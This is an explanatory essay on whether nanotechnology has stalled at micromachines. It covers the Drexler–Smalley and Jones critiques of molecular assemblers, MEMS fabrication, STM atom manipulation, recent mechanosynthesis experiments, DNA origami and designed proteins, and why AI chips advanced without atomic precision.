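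The physicist Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, accepts the calculation but doubts that it is sufficient. Jones (2005), in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, points out that the arm's supports would wobble as well. This matters a great deal. If an arm with a stiffness of 20 stands on a mounting with a stiffness of 20, the two act like springs in a row, and the combined stiffness is

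$$\frac{1}{1/20+1/20} = 10$$

The error rate then rises more than 200 million times. Jones asked for simulations of complete machines in which the mountings vibrate too.

The calculation also leaves out the chemistry. A tip in exactly the right place could still cause the wrong reaction.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought assemblers were physically impossible. *Engines of Creation* had inspired him to work on nanotechnology, but in his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that Drexler's robots would never arrive.

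Smalley gave two reasons in that article. The first was that the arms would be too fat. Each atom affects the bonds of its neighbours, so inserting one means controlling the atoms around it too. He thought this would take a separate arm for each atom, and the arms, which are themselves made of atoms, wouldn't all fit in a space about a nanometre across. The second was that the arms would be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the arm that carried it and the arm often couldn't release it in the right place.

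Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so an arm can move a whole fragment without gripping each atom. Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two reactants. One can sit on a surface and the other on the tip of a single arm. Experimenters have already used this arrangement with microscope tips.

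Stickiness limits the choice of tools, because a tool can release an atom only if the object under construction holds it more tightly than the tool does, or if the arm can break the tool's own bond, as in the twist-and-pull reaction. But Smalley didn't show that no useful set of tools could release atoms in these ways, as his objection requires. Ribosomes, the machines in every cell that build proteins, already join building blocks one at a time in a programmed order without either problem.

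Neither finger argument shows that assemblers are impossible. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who has his own criticisms of Drexler's claims, also thinks Smalley misunderstood key aspects of the proposal, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*.

### Chemistry without water

Smalley's chemical objection was stronger. Drexler had said that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, didn't need fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they can't build anything unstable in water. Living things can make wood and bone, but not steel or a crystal of silicon. Water also helps give enzymes their shape and guides their reactions, so Smalley asked what would replace it in an assembler that used dry chemistry.

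Smalley overstated how much enzymes depend on water. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) reports Drexler's point that researchers have shown since 1984 that many enzymes work outside water.

Drexler's main answer was that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms, rather than a liquid, would bring the reactants together, and they would keep other molecules away. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could imitate a solvent's effects. An arm could hold two reactants in line while their natural vibration made them collide over a trillion times a second, so an arm that performed a million operations a second would get about a million collisions per operation.

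Repeated collisions help only if the reactants don't react in some other way first. In his final letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but he thought it would usually be the wrong one. The intended reaction requires many atoms to shift together along a particular path, and an arm controls only a few of their movements. Drexler had suggested that if some conditions gave the wrong product, designers could change them or choose another product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

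Drexler did not rebut this point. His best evidence that liquid isn't always needed was that manufacturers already make diamond and semiconductors from hot gases, but they don't choose where each atom lands. Neither man knew how long the list was. Moriarty thinks Drexler chose the materials in *Nanosystems* carefully and cleverly, but has never seen why the same methods should work for practically every element. Drexler himself wrote in 1986 that assemblers couldn't build everything that could exist.

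A short list might be enough for some useful products, such as diamond tools. It would be a much bigger problem for self-copying, because an assembler that copies itself has to make every material it contains.

Smalley also feared that stories about runaway nanobots would frighten people away from nanotechnology, and he accused Drexler of having "scared our children". Drexler thought that false assurances that assemblers were impossible would leave governments unprepared. The first and last of the four letters are hostile, and the exchange settled less of the chemistry than it might have.

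### Soft machines

In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), Jones wrote that Drexler's approach to advanced nanotechnology doesn't fundamentally contradict any physical law, but is the one least likely to deliver results.

His reason is that different physical effects matter more in very small machines. In a liquid, viscosity matters far more than momentum, and molecules constantly knock the machine about. Surfaces also stick together strongly, partly because so many of a small object's atoms are on its surface. In a cube ten atoms wide, about 49% of the atoms are on the surface, compared with 0.6% in a cube a thousand atoms wide.

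Living cells use these effects. Random motion brings molecules together, surface forces hold the ones that fit, and the cell's motors work by changing shape. Drexler had argued that if evolution could produce such good machines from soft materials, engineers with diamond should be able to do much better. Jones concludes instead that engineers should copy what evolution has produced, because billions of years of selection have favored designs that work at this scale.

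This is good evidence that soft machines work, but much weaker evidence that stiff ones don't. Evolution had to start from earlier organisms living in water, so it may have missed stiff designs that would work, just as it never produced a jet engine. Jones's points about liquids also don't apply inside a sealed vacuum, where Drexler's arms would operate. Heat and sticky surfaces would still cause trouble there, and Jones's six challenges from 2005 are mostly about these problems.

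One objection is that the parts may not keep their shape. The surface of a crystal often rearranges itself, and small clusters of diamond can acquire a coating like graphite. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, reply that most tiny diamonds don't do this if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap the loose bonds on their surface. A forum comment, *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, gives the example of adamantane, a hydrogen-capped piece of diamond with ten carbon atoms, which survives melting at 270 °C. But these are compact shapes, and Jones was more worried about gears and other odd shapes with strained bonds. He wanted quantum-mechanical calculations for each part.

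Friction is harder to judge. MEMS devices often stick and fail as engineers make them smaller. Jones agrees that clean diamond surfaces should slide easily, especially if their atoms don't line up. Freitas and Merkle point out that experimenters have observed almost frictionless sliding between such surfaces. But Jones cites simulations from 1992 in which friction was much higher than the estimate in *Nanosystems*. Drexler's machines would pack a lot of power into a small space, so even modest friction could produce enough heat to damage them.

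The motor raises problems of both chemistry and precision. Drexler's electric motor, which he only outlined, needs two materials that hold their electrons with different strengths, and current has to jump a tiny gap between moving parts. If one of the materials is a metal, its surface may shift, and the current depends so sharply on the gap's width that vibration could disrupt it. The motor also makes Smalley's short list a more serious problem, since a factory that can make only diamond couldn't make this motor for its copies.

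Jones's fifth challenge is to get raw materials into the vacuum without letting in water or oxygen, which would damage the machinery. Cells have selective pumps, but they let some wrong molecules through. To build a kilogram of carbon from two-carbon molecules, the factory would need about 2.5 × 10²⁵ of them, so if one molecule in a trillion were the wrong kind, 25 trillion would get in. Five filters in a row would let through only one wrong molecule in 10¹⁵ if each let through one in a thousand and they failed independently. Nobody had designed such a filter from rigid parts when Jones wrote.

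Jones's last challenge is to find a route from existing tools to the first assembler. Freitas wants to start with scanning probe microscopes. Drexler prefers to start with soft molecular machines in liquid and use them to build stiffer ones, but Jones can't see how this would work, because the two kinds need incompatible environments.

Most of these questions were still open several years later. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, written around 2014, quotes Jones as saying that there had been some progress on the first three challenges until around 2008, but none that he knew of on the motor or the filter. James Lewis, who wrote the article, agreed that the issues remained "largely unanswered". His admission is significant because Drexler co-founded the institute to promote nanotechnology.

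### The 2006 review

In 2003, the US Congress asked for an independent assessment of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without being placed. The assessment committee decided to consider Drexler's kind of manufacturing as well. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) reports the committee's conclusions.

The committee found that self-assembly already works for materials and fairly simple devices. It doesn't expect simple self-assembly to produce very complex ones, because nothing corrects the mistakes. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that *N* steps all succeed is

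$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \approx e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

With one error in a million steps, 37% of products with a million parts come out perfect, but only 0.005% of those with ten million do. The committee noted that restricting how the parts can move greatly reduces errors. Drexler's arms restrict this movement to an extreme degree, so the reasoning somewhat supports his approach.

The committee couldn't reach a verdict on the assembler itself. It said the technical arguments used accepted science, but that experimenters hadn't demonstrated many of the key ideas. Nobody could reliably predict how many reactions such systems would eventually perform, how fast or efficiently they would work, or how many errors they would make. Calculating that a structure would be stable also isn't enough to work out how to build it, and the necessary tools didn't exist.

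The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right, and a satellite reached orbit 54 years later. Nobody has built a space elevator or found a material strong enough for the cable. The committee didn't say which the assembler would resemble. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

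The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007) involved people from several US national laboratories as well as sceptics, including Jones. He thought it had a good list of things to do but little detail on how to do them.

### Impossible, too expensive or unproved

People often confuse these verdicts. Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* reports that when IEEE Spectrum published an article by Jones in 2008, the magazine's contents page said that nanobots violate the laws of physics. Jones had said in 2004 that they don't.

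The stall at micromachines would be permanent only if molecular assemblers were impossible. Smalley claimed they are, but his arguments don't prove it. Freitas and Merkle point out that a proof would have to rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. That standard is very demanding, but chemists could partly meet it by showing that every plausible tool for some essential reaction fails. If the reactions that work can't produce all of an assembler's parts, the assembler can't copy itself, however precisely its arm can be positioned.

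Jones comes closer to saying that the assembler isn't worth the cost. In a comment below his six challenges, he wrote that as a referee he would recommend rejecting a $50 million proposal to develop it, but would award $2 million for preliminary studies. This judgement could change. Aluminium was a precious metal until the 1880s, when a new process made it cheap. Better simulations or cheaper research could likewise lower the cost of developing the assembler, while a rival technology that did the same jobs could make it even less attractive.

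As far as anyone knows, the assembler is possible, but nobody has proved it. This fits the National Research Council's finding that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would achieve. The fact that nobody has built an assembler yet is weak evidence that it is impossible, because few people have tried. Jones wrote in 2008 of 15 years of "intense research", and Freitas and Merkle replied that there had been none on diamond-like machines.

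Nanotechnology could advance beyond MEMS even if Drexler's design were proved unworkable. Ribosomes are only about 25 nanometres across, and engineers can already modify some of the cell's machines. Nanotechnology would therefore stall permanently at MEMS only if soft machines failed as well. Soft machines could fall far short of an assembler, especially in the materials they can make, and still do a great deal that no micrometre-sized device can.

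## Micromachines and atom-by-atom assembly in practice

Most people already own several micromachines. Microelectromechanical systems (MEMS) in phones sense movement and pick up voices, and others in cars detect crashes so that the airbags deploy. Manufacturers sell billions of these devices a year, for about $15 billion. Nobody has built an assembler, a machine that could make products atom by atom. But laboratories have built a good deal that falls between micromachines and an assembler, and some of the best results are from 2025 and 2026.

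### Making a micromachine

Factories make most MEMS with four steps borrowed from chipmaking:

1. Deposit a layer of glass about 2 micrometres thick on a silicon wafer, then a layer of silicon on top. Holes in the glass let the silicon attach to the wafer at a few points.
2. Pattern the silicon by coating it with a light-sensitive film, shining ultraviolet light through a mask, and washing away part of the film.
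3. Etch away the silicon that the film doesn't protect, which leaves the outlines of plates, beams and springs.
4. Release the moving parts by dissolving the glass underneath them.

The parts are cheap because one wafer holds so many. Zyvex Labs' *Molecular Nanotechnology*, an overview from the 2000s, estimates that a four-inch wafer can hold 500,000 parts measuring 10 by 100 micrometres. Each would cost 2 to 7 cents in a prototype run and about a tenth of a cent in mass production.

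An accelerometer is a good example of how such a device works. A small silicon plate hangs from springs, and when the phone speeds up, the plate lags behind. If the acceleration is *a* and the plate naturally vibrates *f* times a second, it moves by

$$x = \frac{a}{(2\pi f)^2}$$

With *f* at 5,000, gravity moves it about 10 nanometres. Fixed plates sit 2 micrometres away on either side. The movement narrows one gap by 0.5% and widens the other, which changes how much electric charge each pair of plates can hold, and a circuit measures the difference.

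A thousandth of that acceleration moves the plate by 0.01 nanometres, about a fifteenth of the length of a carbon bond in diamond, and good sensors can detect this. So a micromachine can measure distances far smaller than an atom, but it can't use this precision to put an atom in place, because the measurement is an average over the whole plate and nobody knows exactly where the individual atoms at its edge are.

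### Why smaller micromachines don't become assemblers

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that machines could build smaller machines, which could build still smaller ones, until they were handling atoms. MEMS seem to be a large part of the way there, and Broderick listed them as both a route to molecular assembly and a point where nanotechnology might stall.

Etching removes material in bulk. If the edge it leaves is uneven by 2 nanometres, or roughly ten atoms, the error is 0.1% of the width of a 2-micrometre beam, which hardly matters, but 20% of the width of a 10-nanometre beam. An assembler also has to form chosen chemical bonds, which etching can't do at any size.

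Sticking gets worse too. The attraction between two smooth, flat surfaces a distance *d* apart, per unit of area, is

$$\frac{F}{A} = \frac{H}{6\pi d^3}$$

where *H* depends on the material and is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules for silicon. At a gap of 10 nanometres, this is more than 200,000 times the weight of a silicon plate 2 micrometres thick. If engineers make the plate ten times smaller in every direction, its weight falls a thousandfold but its surface only a hundredfold, so the ratio becomes ten times worse. Real surfaces are rough and touch at only a few points, which helps a lot. Engineers also add bumps and coatings to keep parts from sticking, but there isn't much room for a bump on a part a few atoms wide.

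Zyvex Labs lists similar drawbacks. Micromachined bearings wear because their surfaces aren't atomically precise, and designers can use only materials that a chip factory accepts. The company still thought MEMS were a promising start, because surface forces dominate at both the micrometre and nanometre scales and engineers can watch micrometre-sized parts through a microscope. Engineers could build a crude assembler from MEMS parts and learn how to coordinate many small arms. That seems sensible, but it is practice for only the mechanical half of the problem.

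### The forecasts

Drexler's forecasts were wrong. In 1993, according to a database of predictions at Elon University, he expected computing devices to reach molecular size around 2015, when a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. In 1995 he expected nanotechnology within 20 years, or by 2015. The fastest computer of mid-1993 did about 6 × 10¹⁰ calculations a second. An RTX 5080 graphics card, which is too big for a pocket, does about 900 times as many, though in less precise arithmetic.

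Zyvex is the most informative case, because it had money and a single aim. The software entrepreneur Jim Von Ehr founded it in Texas in 1997 to build Drexler's assembler. The company hoped for first results by 2010. Freitas and Merkle report that in March 2004 Von Ehr announced a ten-year plan to build an assembler and admitted that an earlier plan had been more ambitious. *Assembly Pathway to Nanotechnology* (Von Ehr, 2005) describes working down from millimetre-sized parts to micrometre-sized and then nanometre-sized ones.

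The last stage didn't arrive by 2014 and hasn't arrived since. *From Lab to Market* (Von Ehr, 2017) reports that Zyvex sold high-performance materials and tools for handling very small objects, and spun off both businesses as separate companies. None of these products made the next one much easier to develop, as a self-improving machine would have.

Kurzweil expected microscopic robots to scan living brains from the inside by about 2030, and he now expects robots to connect brains to computers in the 2030s. As of December 2026, no existing machine could build such a robot with atomic precision, so 2030 looks far too early.

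Ralph Merkle wrote in MIT Technology Review in 1997 that the scientifically correct answer to when nanotechnology would arrive was "I don't know". But he argued that computers could keep improving at their usual pace only if molecular manufacturing arrived by about 2010 or 2020. No assembler had arrived by 2020, so the remaining question is whether computers needed one to keep up that pace.

### Moving atoms with a microscope

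Atom-by-atom work began with the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which holds a sharp tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the tiny current that flows across the gap. In 1989 researchers at IBM used one to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface and spell the company's name. The atoms stuck only weakly to the nickel, which was kept at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and would have drifted out of place if it had warmed up.

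Later teams moved many more atoms and broke stronger bonds. In 2008 a group in Japan swapped individual silicon and tin atoms at room temperature to write the letters "Si". In 2016 researchers in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by arranging thousands of gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. Neither group built anything that rose above the surface.

Hydrogen lithography is the most practical of these methods. A layer of hydrogen atoms makes a silicon surface unreactive. The microscope's current knocks off selected hydrogen atoms, and a gas then reacts with the silicon only where they are missing. Researchers have used this method to put single phosphorus atoms into transistors and quantum devices. However, the gas molecules land at random angles. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reports that atomically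 precise placement has worked for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

Zyvex's successor, Zyvex Labs, began selling a machine for atomically precise patterning in 2022. The physicist Michelle Simmons called it the first commercial tool of its kind (AIwire, 2022). In September 2024 the company copied a test pattern from IMEC, a Belgian chip research centre, at 40% of its original size. The repeating lines were 7.7 nanometres apart, compared with 19 in the original, according to Zyvex Labs' *Atomically-Precise Nano-Imprint Lithography*.

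The method's weakness is speed. The same article cites Tennant's law, a rule of thumb in which the output of a lithography tool falls with the fifth power of the resolution. Drawing lines twice as fine takes 2⁵, or 32, times as long. Going from 19 nanometres to 7.7 would take about 90 times as long. Zyvex Labs wants to speed up the process by using many tips at once. Its president, John Randall, told Dallas Innovates that the present system isn't meant for manufacturing.

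### Mechanosynthesis in 2025 and 2026

Both of the main chemical steps in hydrogen lithography depend partly on chance or on an electric current. In mechanosynthesis, the tool's movement has to make the bond. The best mechanosynthesis results so far come from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, a sister company of the firm that prints Canada's banknotes. Its researchers include Freitas and Merkle.

The basic problem with using an ordinary STM here is that nobody knows how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. CBN's researchers swapped the roles of tip and sample. They scatter tall molecules over a flat piece of silicon, and each molecule acts as a tip of known structure. The probe above them is blunt and ends in a flat silicon terrace tens of nanometres wide. As the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule images the terrace, which is also where the researchers build.

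Barrera and colleagues make the probes by micromachining. They use ultraviolet light and a chemical etch to carve pyramids about 200 micrometres tall, then heat them to 1,200 °C, which rearranges the top into clean, flat layers. MEMS techniques did help with atom-by-atom assembly, as Broderick thought they might, but by providing laboratory equipment rather than through ever smaller machines.

The molecule is a cage much like adamantane, the ten-carbon piece of diamond, with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three legs attach it to the silicon. A pair of carbon atoms sits on top, under a protective iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves the carbon extremely reactive. The researchers then set the voltage to zero, so that no current can drive the reaction, and push the probe and the molecule together.

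In their first published test, the carbon pulled a single chosen hydrogen atom off the probe in 27 of 28 trials. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the harder task of adding material. The team removes two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the probe with an electric current and lines up a molecule beneath the gap. It then pushes the probe and molecule together, 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt, and takes an image after each one until the image shows a change. When the probe pulls back, the bond between carbon and germanium usually breaks, and the carbon pair stays on the probe.

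The largest structure was an X made of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. The team also put two pairs side by side, then added another pair to each to make two chains of four carbon atoms. Nobody had reported that chain on silicon before.

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
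| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the success rates of the four carbon steps gives about a 70% chance of making both chains without an error. In the most common identified error, which occurred in 9 of 351 attempts, the carbon took a hydrogen atom instead of attaching.

The same tool was much less reliable on silicon without the hydrogen layer. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts (54%). It often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can reach. They used it to carve an L shape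 by removing about ten atoms.

### What the experiments say about the old objections

In these experiments the tool releases the carbon, which Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem would have prevented. His stronger objection was that very few reactions would work reliably when an arm pushes molecules together. CBN's list of reactions is still short, but it now includes removing hydrogen, adding carbon to silicon, adding carbon to carbon, and removing silicon.

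In his 1997 article, Merkle described four tools that he thought could build a wide range of stiff structures from carbon and hydrogen. One would remove hydrogen with a reactive carbon pair, one would deposit carbon pairs, one would add single carbon atoms, and one would put hydrogen back. CBN has working versions of the first two, though on silicon instead of diamond.

Chemists can't yet predict the outcomes well, which is a point in Smalley's favour. Cowie and colleagues calculated that breaking the carbon–germanium bond takes 5.20 electronvolts and breaking the carbon–silicon bond takes 5.14. On those figures, the carbon should be bound slightly more tightly to the tool than to the silicon. In practice it nearly always stays on the silicon, so a designer who relied on the calculation alone might have rejected a tool that works.

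Current work is still very far from an assembler. Merkle wanted fewer than one error in a billion operations, and an error rate of 7% is 70 million times higher. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true error rate of almost 2%. Correcting mistakes would help. Blue and colleagues sometimes dislodged an extra silicon atom and then removed it with another molecule. If a machine could find and repair every error, a high error rate would only slow the work down.

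But speed is already a problem. Merkle calculated that an assembler would have to complete each operation in a fraction of a millisecond to copy itself in about a day. CBN's researchers take a new image after every push and need a fresh molecule for every pair of atoms. If they could place one pair an hour, the 4 million atoms in the arm from *Nanosystems* would take them about 230 years, even if they made no mistakes.

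These results also all come from one company, which wants to sell the technology and keeps most of the underlying data private. The researchers identify what they have built by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, which is good evidence but can't confirm every detail of the bonds.

CBN is behind its own schedule too. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) announced $40 million for a $220 million project and said it would be the first to undertake atomically precise manufacturing on a commercial scale. The project was to last five years, according to *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (Henderson, 2019). Seven years later, the largest structure CBN has published is the X of 18 carbon atoms. Still, the announcement may have promised too much for reasons that had little to do with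 chemistry, since ministers and companies like to announce ambitious projects. In print, the progress from removing hydrogen to building small carbon structures took about five months.

### DNA and designed proteins

Chemists have made structures in much larger quantities by letting molecules assemble themselves. In the 1990s a laboratory at New York University used branched pieces of DNA to make a cube and a more complicated solid, whose edges were double helices (Scientific American's *How far are we from realizing practical benefits from nanotechnology?*). The pieces have matching ends, so each sticks only to its intended neighbours.

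DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, made this far easier. It starts with a single strand of DNA from a virus, about 7,000 bases long. A designer adds around 200 short strands that each match two or more separate parts of the long one and pull them together. As the heated mixture cools, the long strand folds into a chosen shape about 100 nanometres across.

Each copy contains nearly half a million atoms, and a small drop can hold hundreds of billions of copies. CBN's X has 18 carbon atoms and took many separate operations. But origami controls position much less tightly. Every atom has the right neighbours, but the whole structure bends and wobbles, and designers can usually place an attached part only to within a few nanometres.

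Proteins are better at holding individual atoms in place, as enzymes show, but they used to be very hard to design. A chain of 100 amino acids can have any of 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, sequences, and only a tiny share fold into anything useful. AI has made useful sequences much easier to find. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Newer programs work in the other direction, with one proposing a shape for a given job and another suggesting sequences that should fold into it. Researchers then make and test a modest number of candidates. David Baker, a pioneer of protein design, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's creators.

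In 2022 South Korea approved a Covid vaccine based on a protein particle that researchers had designed by computer. MNT Weekly Delta (2026), an unsigned newsletter, reports animal tests of small designed proteins that act on cell receptors, and a new company to sell them. It also reports design rules that make DNA origami fold faster and fail less often.

AI has so far done much more for these soft materials than for mechanosynthesis. Protein designers could train models on a public collection of well over 100,000 known structures, whereas the published data on mechanosynthesis cover several hundred attempts with a few molecules. More experiments would narrow that gap, but at CBN's pace they would accumulate slowly.

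Soft materials also have limits that better design won't remove. Zyvex Labs gives the example of a good electrical conductor that works in a vacuum at 200 °C, which an assembler should be able to make easily but biochemistry is extremely unlikely to produce. Drexler hopes that designed proteins could build the first stiff machines, but nobody has done this, and whether they could is still an open question.

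### Has nanotechnology stalled at micromachines?

"Stalled at MEMS" describes 2026 fairly accurately for machines with moving parts that people design, mass-produce and sell. The forecasters of the 1990s expected far more by now, and Broderick's sceptical option described the following quarter-century better than his enthusiastic sources did.

"Stalled at micromachines" is a poor description of nanotechnology as a whole. Designed proteins are molecular products, and they are on the market. Laboratories can make and break chosen bonds by mechanical force, which was still mostly simulated when Smalley and Drexler debated in 2003. The mainstream of the field has taken some notice of mechanosynthesis, which the programme of EIPBN (2026), a nanofabrication conference, lists among its highlights. The field's abilities rose noticeably between December 2025 and June 2026, so they had not stalled.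 Progress towards an assembler has been very slow for most of its history, with very little funding, and the recent burst is too short to show whether it will continue.

There is no sign of the feedback that made the assembler so important. Nobody has used a molecular arm to build part of another one. Until somebody does, each improvement will depend on people, microscopes and budgets, and nanotechnology will advance at the speed of an ordinary laboratory science.

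### Did AI need assemblers?

Merkle based his deadline on the limits of lithography, the use of light to draw circuits. Those limits seemed fundamental, and he thought chipmakers would have to replace lithography within about a decade. He expected that circuits would soon need every atom in the right place, so the enormous demand for better computers would fund molecular manufacturing.

The demand turned out to be real, but ordinary chipmaking met it. Manufacturers learned to draw finer patterns in several passes, stood transistors on edge to save space, and from 2019 used extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Computing per dollar kept growing at about its long-run rate, a factor of 1.5 a year, and AI companies bought far more chips. AI therefore reached its 2026 abilities without assemblers.

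Transistors are still much larger than the logic elements Merkle had in mind. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors on roughly 1,600 square millimetres of silicon. That is about 7,700 square nanometres per transistor, enough for some 50,000 atoms in a single layer. Merkle mentioned designs for logic elements with fewer than 1,000 atoms in total. Such devices probably would require atomic precision, as he said, but computers have not needed them as soon as he expected.

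Moravec explained the economics better in a passage that Broderick quoted in 1997, saying that radical alternatives "don't have a competitive chance" while conventional methods keep improving. According to SemiAnalysis' *how to kill 2 monopolies with 1 tool*, an EUV machine costs $225 million and can produce more than $650 million of finished wafers a year, though with many other costs. The budget for CBN's whole project, set in Canadian dollars, would not have covered the price of one machine. Chipmakers invest where they can earn a return within a few years, so a booming market for AI chips may even have drawn talent and investment away from atom-by-atom methods.

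Moravec also expected the alternatives to jump ahead once conventional progress faltered, and that point may be getting closer. Owen, Fuchs and colleagues write in *Fabrication of Atomically-precise Nanoimprint Masks by STM Lithography* that the present EUV machines will probably be the last to improve the resolution of optical lithography. They work for Zyvex Labs, which sells a rival method. The newest EUV machines can draw features of 8 nanometres, and at least one start-up is trying X-rays instead.

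The proposal is much more modest than an assembler. A microscope would slowly write one master pattern with atomic precision, and a factory would then press copies of it into soft material. This avoids much of the speed problem, because the slow step happens only once. If it works, chipmakers could finally start paying for atomic precision to meet the demand for better AI chips, but they would be buying better stamps and would still have no need for a machine that copies itself.
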